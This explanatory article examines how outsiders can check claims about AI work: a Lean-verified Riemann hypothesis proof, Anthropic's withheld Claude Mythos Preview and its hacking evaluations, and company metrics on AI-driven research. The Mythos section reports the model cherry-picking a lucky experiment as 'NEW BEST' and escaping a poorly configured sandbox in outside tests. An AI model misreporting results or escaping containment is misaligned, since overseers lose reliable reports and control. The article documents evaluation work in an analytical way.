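Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs were correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). A Lean file states a theorem and then gives the steps that lead to it. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The author's reputation doesn't affect the result, and the kernel rejects any step the file doesn't justify, even one that most mathematicians would accept as obvious.

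Lean's kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. A file could define "Riemann hypothesis" as the statement that 1 + 1 = 2 and then prove it. An author can also mark a missing step with the word "sorry", which makes Lean treat the step as proved, or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean reports both, but a reader has to check its output to notice them.

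In April 2025, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025) announced a version that compiled without errors and contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The hypothesis remained open for another 19 months. Lean code can pass both tests and still fail to prove the hypothesis if its definitions or axioms are wrong.

### The four criteria

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge posted his proof, the Xena Project blog set out four criteria for judging claims that Lean has checked a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied these criteria to his code. Because the criteria already existed, nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

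The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be correct. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), who worked at universities in Switzerland and Germany, had described that version 20 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Their statement is one sentence: if the zeta function is zero at a number other than 1 or a negative even integer, the real part of that number is 1/2. Experts can compare that sentence with the textbook version, even though none of them could read the 17 million lines that prove it.

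The code then had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. They all got the same exported file of the raw proof. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 source files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

The code also had to prove the right statement. A file can display the correct theorem in one place and prove a similar-looking one in another, which is hard to notice among 17 million lines. The checkers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that didn't depend on Alpöge's code. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem he had proved and found them identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge hadn't assumed the hypothesis to prove it.

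Finally, the proof had to be valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several checkers other people had written in different programming languages. Sutherland's runs took about 28 minutes with one checker and just over 3 minutes with another. Lean code can run commands while it compiles, so a hostile author could try to tamper with the check. To prevent this, the checkers worked on the exported file, which contains only the logical steps.

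Several checkers are better than one only if they don't share the same fault. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argued that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. That reduces the risk from programming errors, but every version could still follow the same flawed rule of logic. Two of the checkers address this problem with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming only standard set theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

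A conventional proof takes much longer to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. In late November they were still working through it.

### Attempts to understand the proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original. It proves the same five main statements and has passed independent checks, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The original length was therefore a poor measure of how hard the problem was or how much Claude had accomplished.

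Outsiders have also begun to explain the argument in words. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 15-step outline. Two other accounts run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI wrote much of both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full by the start of December. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI system to write another account in a few days, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note on the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

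As with Navier–Stokes, a written account could contain mistakes that the Lean code doesn't. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the hypothesis is true, but they need the written accounts to understand why. In late November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof by applying its method to a wider family of zeta functions. The group's code compiles, but it relies on three extra axioms meant to state published theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, so at the start of December this result was less secure than Alpöge's, although both were "checked in Lean".

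The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer to decide. According to International Business Times, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. Those rules predate proofs of this kind, and the delay is no reason to doubt the theorem.

### What still rests on Alpöge's word

Alpöge posted the proof the day after Anthropic's listing. Mint reported that he had found it late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. In his note he called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The delay weakens the most cynical reading, that Anthropic used the proof to raise the price of its offering, because the company would have needed to announce it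 before the sale. Anthropic may still have benefited from the publicity afterwards, but neither possibility affects whether the proof is valid.

Motive matters again when the claim is about Claude. Anthropic published far more about how Claude reached its modest result in August than Alpöge has published about how they reached the historic result in November.

| What readers might want to know | Zeta result, August 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
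|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics right? | Lean proof published | Lean proof published |
| Which version of Claude? | An unreleased research version, not named | An internal version, not named |
| What did people contribute? | Detailed transcripts published | Alpöge's summary, without his prompts |
| How much computing power? | 31 million output tokens | Not disclosed |
| How many attempts failed? | 650 ideas in the first session | Not disclosed |

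Alpöge says that he chose the direction and Claude supplied crucial steps. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many the proof needed. He also says that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, which is based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

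There is reason to believe Alpöge about Claude's share. As a new graduate, he told CNN Türk that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, so he gives up some of the glory by crediting Claude with the decisive steps. But his employer sells Claude, and its shareholders gain more if Claude did the difficult part than if a brilliant number theorist used it as an assistant.

Even if Alpöge had secretly spent a year on the proof, the code would have grown by about 48,000 lines a day, so a program must have written nearly all of it. Outsiders would need the prompts and transcripts to learn who had the ideas. If Alpöge gave Claude a detailed plan and it filled in the steps, Anthropic has an excellent assistant for experts. If he gave it a few hints and Claude devised the plan, the model might do similar work for people with much less training. The August result makes the second possibility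 easier to believe, because it involved a non-mathematician who sent messages of encouragement, but that result was much smaller.

The computing cost matters for similar reasons. If the proof took $10,000 worth of computing, thousands of research groups could attempt comparable problems once they had such a model, but only a few companies could if it took $100 million. Hindustan Times wrote that Alpöge hadn't revealed his budget and that Anthropic had declined to comment.

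A fair test of these questions would need the same internal version of Claude, an open problem, and outside mathematicians who record every prompt and every failure. Anthropic would have to agree to make that version available, and if it replaces the version without keeping a copy, the test will no longer be possible. Giving the Riemann hypothesis to a future version would not settle the questions, because the proof is now public and will end up in training data.

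## Claude Mythos Preview: claims about a withheld model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld the model from the public. The best evidence for its claims about the model was a collection of security flaws in software that people were still using, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish it in full, unlike its mathematical proofs. Outsiders have since tested some of the claims.

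### From leak to announcement

The public learned of the model in late March, when a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included two drafts of one launch post, which differed only in the model's name ("Mythos" or "Capybara"). The drafts described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model and called it "a step change".

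The leaked documents were drafts of a public announcement, so they had the same bias as the finished version. Leaks can be good evidence when their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them, but these drafts were written for the public.

Axios reported that Anthropic was also privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. A private warning is somewhat more believable than a launch post because it doesn't directly win customers. But officials write regulations and award contracts, so Anthropic still had reason to impress them.

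On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave more than 40 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined a programme called Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months.

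The company's technical post that day was more restrained. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but they added that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 on about a thousand runs.

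Unknown flaws also make a good test because a model can't have memorized them from its training data. But over 99% of the flaws remained unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic commitments to several of the flaws and promised to reveal the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. The 135 days start only when a flaw is reported, so flaws still awaiting review have no deadline.

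### Seventeen benchmarks out of eighteen

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 benchmarks in it and found that the model led on 17, by a median of 13.1 points. On the other, a multilingual knowledge test, Mythos Preview scored 92.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92.6 and 93.6. R&D World noted that nobody had independently verified the figures.

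The count makes the model's lead over rival companies sound broader than the evidence shows. Seven of the 18 rows in R&D World's table compare Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, because they have no published score from OpenAI or Google. Mythos Preview led other companies' models on 10 of the remaining 11 benchmarks. One lead was 94.5 to 94.3 on GPQA Diamond, a difference of less than half a question on a 198-question test. Other leads were too large for chance to explain, such as the one on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, where the model scored 77.8 and its nearest rival scored 57.7.

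Contamination could have inflated some of these scores. The critic writing for effective altruists pointed out that Anthropic had checked only a few benchmarks for it, and that the model did noticeably worse on the questions it was least likely to have memorised. Those questions may be harder, though. Anthropic also argued that memorisation didn't account for most of the improvement.

### Objections to the hacking results

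Soon after the announcement, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected on X that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist. She also objected that Anthropic hadn't compared the model with existing tools that search code for flaws, such as Coverity and Semgrep.

The false-positive rate matters because people have to read the reports. If a tool flags 10,000 flaws and 90% of them aren't real, engineers must check ten reports on average to find each real one. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* added that the system card's cybersecurity chapter didn't give the number of previously unknown flaws the model had found. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but it could have published a total and an error rate without helping attackers.

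The technical post contained a partial answer to Khlaaf. Most of the flaws it discussed were memory errors, which a standard program can confirm automatically, and Carlini and colleagues said they hadn't yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Expert contractors had also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But those 198 were a small share of several thousand reports, and memory errors are the easiest kind of flaw to confirm, so the model could have been much less reliable on other kinds.

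On her second point, Anthropic could say only that one flaw in FFmpeg had survived 16 years of automated testing and human review. Existing methods had missed a flaw the model could find, but a fair comparison would also have to count the flaws that those methods find and the model misses.

Another objection concerned the most quoted success rate. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five trials per group. It succeeded in 181 of the 250 trials (72%), while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The critic who wrote for effective altruists objected that nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences.

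Anthropic had disclosed all of this in its system card, so the fault lay mainly with people who repeated the 72% without the rest. The company argued that recognising the two most useful bugs from any starting point was itself a skill. It also reported that the model could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. That is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only "72% against 1%" would imagine a far more general ability than the test showed.

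The system card also reports that in the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up each claim, the contribution turned out to be real but smaller than they had first thought, or different. These people had full access and no customers to persuade, so selection and honest mistakes can inflate insider reports even without a commercial motive. In one case, the model itself selected a favorable result by running about 160 more experiments after finishing a task, mostly repeating identical code, and recording a lucky measurement as "NEW BEST".

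### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Many people doubted that Anthropic was withholding the model for safety. R&D World wrote that a shortage of computing power had probably contributed. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool, said the company managed capacity "thoughtfully". The leaked drafts support this suspicion better than anything outsiders found. In them, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

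Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* suspected that the claims were publicity for the coming share sale, since a company gains from seeming to have a model too powerful to sell. It quoted Gary Marcus as saying "I feel that we were played" and Yann LeCun as calling the affair "BS from self-delusion", but neither remark is evidence of what the model could do.

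Anthropic said it withheld the model because attackers might use it, but never claimed that this was the only reason. The system card says the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking ability. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls that ability "one of our primary motivations". Both wordings allow that cost may also have been a reason. Graham also told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If that is true, Anthropic gave up less revenue by withholding it than many people assumed, and the decision is weaker evidence of the model's power than a cancelled launch would have been.

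### A simulated company network

The best outside evidence on the model's hacking ability came from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

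Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the multi-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

These results confirm that the model was a clear improvement and that Anthropic hadn't made up the model's abilities. They don't show that it could break into a well-run company. The simulated network had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute said it therefore couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The model failed to complete a second simulation, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower.

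In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate on The Last Ones doubled, although the number of successes rose from three to six. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before.

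By the time of the May results, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model for security work, had also taken over the whole of The Last Ones in its best attempt, The Decoder reported. Graham had expected rivals to have similar models in six months at the earliest, but on this test he was wrong within six weeks. He knew Anthropic's model from the inside, but not OpenAI's. Axios had reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, though Graham may have had a stricter standard of similarity in mind.

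The system card also includes results from unnamed outside testers. In their tests, the model could escape from a poorly configured sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) but found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

### A senator's account of a general's account

A much more dramatic claim circulated in June. Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that General Joshua Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, had told him the model needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist repeated the remark, and social media users presented it as news that AI had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA).

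Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explained that Warner was describing an internal exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the claim literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result probably depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

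Rudd was in a position to know what happened and doesn't sell AI, so his account would deserve real weight if he gave it himself and described the test conditions. The public has only Warner's summary, which he gave while arguing for mandatory testing of new models. The NSA hasn't said what it found.

### The 16-hour estimate and the trend

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May it estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks aren't suited to measuring anything longer. The figure is therefore a lower bound and doesn't show how far the model exceeded its predecessors.

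In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to how people interpreted METR's graph. The graph covers only software tasks, so it doesn't show that the model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, let alone do them reliably. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

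Anthropic had reached a different conclusion with its own version of that index. Its models' scores had been rising fairly steadily, then rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the company placed the start of the acceleration. Anthropic said Mythos Preview's score had large error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough for it, and that the result was sensitive to which benchmarks the company included.

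Both findings could be correct. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and tracks only Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, its own rate of progress could have increased while the industry's stayed steady. A general index can also hide an unusual strength in one field, and the institute's tests suggest that hacking was one. But the phrase "step change" in March also covered reasoning and coding, where the evidence for a break with the past is weaker.

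### What happened to the thousands of flaws

In May, Anthropic published much of what Khlaaf had asked for in April. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those.

| Outcome of the review | Number | Share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|
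| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaws of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Not real flaws | 165 | 9.4% |

A false-positive rate of 9.4% is low enough for the reports to be useful. The severity ratings were less accurate than expected from April's figures. Reviewers agreed that 69% of the real flaws were high or critical, so the model had overrated almost a third of them.

Anthropic projected that the full set of 6,202 reports would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or 62.4%. This assumes that the unreviewed reports would be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones. In April the company had said it sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, and if it was still doing so, the rate for the remaining reports may be lower. Reviewers had confirmed about 1,100 serious flaws in open-source software, which was still short of "thousands".

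Companies with access reported good results too. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. Outsiders can't check this because Cloudflare's internal code is private. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. Mozilla's result is easier to check because Firefox's code is public, and the fact that its engineers fixed the flaws is evidence that they were real.

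Open-source projects moved much more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Three months later, the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed.

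Anthropic blamed the delay on the need for people to review each finding before reporting it, which is plausible. The delay doesn't show that the flaws are false, but maintainers had not yet had the chance to confirm or reject roughly nine in ten of the findings.

### The public release in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and offered the organisations using Mythos Preview an upgrade to Mythos 5, a new restricted model. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models, and the company said it would have to suspend access for all customers. The interruption was temporary, and by September Anthropic had released an updated version, Fable 5.1.

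Fable 5 let outsiders test much of what Anthropic had claimed for this class of model in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Epoch AI found, for example, that Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath benchmark. The model was much less useful for testing the claims about hacking. It sends some high-risk cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and Anthropic admitted that it would also send some legitimate security work there. A member of the public who tried to measure Fable 5's hacking ability might therefore have measured Opus 4.8's.

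The release is some evidence of Anthropic's motives. The company said in April that it would develop safeguards before offering such models widely, and it did so within about two months. A shortage of computing power might explain why the company withheld the whole model in April, but it doesn't easily explain why the company sold a similar model in June and blocked only the dangerous uses.

In September, the strongest claims about hacking still came from Anthropic, which reported, based on internal tests, that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the best cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

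### The claims one by one

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models | Confirmed | The AI Security Institute measured 22 steps out of 32, against 16 for Opus 4.6 |
| It was "far ahead" of every other model at hacking | Partly confirmed | It led the institute's tests in April, but by mid-May an OpenAI model could also finish The Last Ones |
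| Rivals would need six to 18 months to release similar models | Contradicted, on one test | The institute's May results, as The Decoder reported them |
| It found thousands of serious unknown flaws | Partly confirmed | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software by May, according to Anthropic; VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in September |
| It could turn Firefox crashes into working attacks 72% of the time | Still untested by outsiders | Anthropic's own second test showed that the rate depended on two bugs |
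| It led on 17 of 18 benchmarks | Still untested by outsiders | R&D World took every figure for the model from the system card |
| It was well above the earlier trend in general ability | Still untested | Marcus cites an index that puts it near the trend, but Anthropic's version uses different benchmarks |
| It made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026 | Still untested | Anthropic restricted the model, so few attackers could have used it |

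Outsiders may never be able to check the April benchmark scores. They would need the version Anthropic tested then, and the institute was already testing a newer one in May. The claim about cyberattacks is even harder to check, because the restriction was meant to stop it from coming true. A year without a major attack could mean either that the claim was wrong or that the restriction worked.

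## Companies' measurements of AI in their own research

Outsiders could test some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview once they had access to the model. It's harder for them to check how much AI helps a company build its next model, because the company does both the work and the measuring internally. The question matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and train its own successor without human help. Anthropic and OpenAI say they haven't reached that point, and both have published figures on their progress toward it.

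### Lines of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic divides the number of merged lines it can trace to Claude by the total number of merged lines. It considers the result conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's code, and some of the remaining lines weren't written by people either.

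Estimates of how much code Claude writes depend on which lines are counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed 2025 articles reporting that Claude was already writing 90% of the company's code. To check the figure, a sceptic would need Anthropic's rule for attributing lines to Claude, especially when an engineer has heavily edited Claude's draft, and a random sample of merged code to test the rule on.

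Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI can mislead, because it doesn't measure what the code is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If that engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, the new total is 800, and Claude wrote at least 640 of them. The other 160 or so are more than the engineer merged per day in 2024, so most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it. If Claude takes 800 lines to build a feature that an engineer once built in 100, the company can truthfully report eight times as much code, all of it written by AI, while its customers get the same feature.

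Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model of what the rise implies for researchers' real speed, though he noted that some of his colleagues disagree with it. The discussion of his model raised a limit on how much faster coding could speed up research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding suddenly took no time, they could produce twice as many results and would write twice as much code. To write eight times as much, they would have to use at least four times as much code for the same amount of other work. They might do so because testing an idea in code has become quick, even if good ideas are as rare as before.

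Two studies of developers outside the AI companies measured results as well as activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code remained more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks. Anthropic's engineers have newer models and may do better, but checking this would require figures on what they finished and how well it worked, alongside the line counts.

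### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate such gains.

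METR's evidence came from a randomised trial that it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

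These developers had no AI product to sell and knew their projects well, so this was an honest mistake. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut in time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The slowdown no longer applies, because the models are much better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it, so the experiment missed some of the tasks where AI helped most.

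METR still doesn't trust staff's estimates. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In informal Slack polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

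### The 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The new version must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

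The 52-fold figure describes how fast the program runs, not how fast Claude or Anthropic works. A training run that took 52 minutes would take one, but if such runs made up 10% of a research project's time, the project would take just under 10% less time. The size of the gain also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. Anthropic puts more weight on the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold, which is reasonable because both models started with the same code.

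A sceptic would need the starting code, the finished programs and the checks to confirm that the fast version hadn't skipped necessary work. They would also want to know how many attempts each model made, and what a person could achieve with the same time and computing power as Claude. Anthropic could probably publish this test without revealing how it trains its large models, although future models might then learn the solutions.

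### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL4, the "leads" level, completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AI can therefore "lead" on this scale by carrying out someone else's request, without choosing the problem itself. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

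To produce the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude then investigated how staff did the work and how much AI they used, and that a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

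A fairly small bias in the judge could raise the index a lot. If Claude really led 10% of the work, and the judge wrongly placed 18% of the rest at AL4, the index would be 26%. The same error rate in February would have put the index well above 1%, so this bias alone probably can't explain the rise. But it could explain part of the rise if many tasks had moved up to AL3 by August, where a judge could more easily mistake them for AL4.

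A sceptic would need independent people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and would need to know how Anthropic weighted the tasks, because 26 short tasks out of 100 might take only 5% of the time. The measurement also misses work that staff never write down. For example, a researcher might decide on a walk that an experiment isn't worth running, and Slack may have no record of that decision even if it was one of the most valuable of the week.

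### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used the term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set a goal the previous autumn of building such a system by September 2026.

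The definition sets no pass mark, so a system could meet it by completing one such task in ten, or nine in ten. This gave OpenAI considerable freedom to decide that it had met its own deadline. To check such a claim, a sceptic would need a list of tasks chosen in advance, a pass mark, and the results of every attempt.

OpenAI supported the claim mainly with figures on how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown considerably,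 which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

### Findings that don't flatter the companies

OpenAI also said in its post that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This makes the intern look less independent. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days, which probably need help more often.

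Another disclosure suggests that OpenAI gave up less by being cautious than it might seem. In the week after it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

Anthropic published a test of Claude's research judgement along with a less flattering check on it. The test took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

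The August risk report that described Model 2 was also unflattering. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in high-stakes situations from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Even an outsider with all those test results might therefore have been unable to tell how much better Model 2 was.

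In September Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, though its staff reported fourfold gains. The statement may have served the company's interests, because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff carried out an outside check at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which Anthropic describes as separate from the work of its embedded evaluators. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

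METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Size | What it describes |
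|---|---|---|
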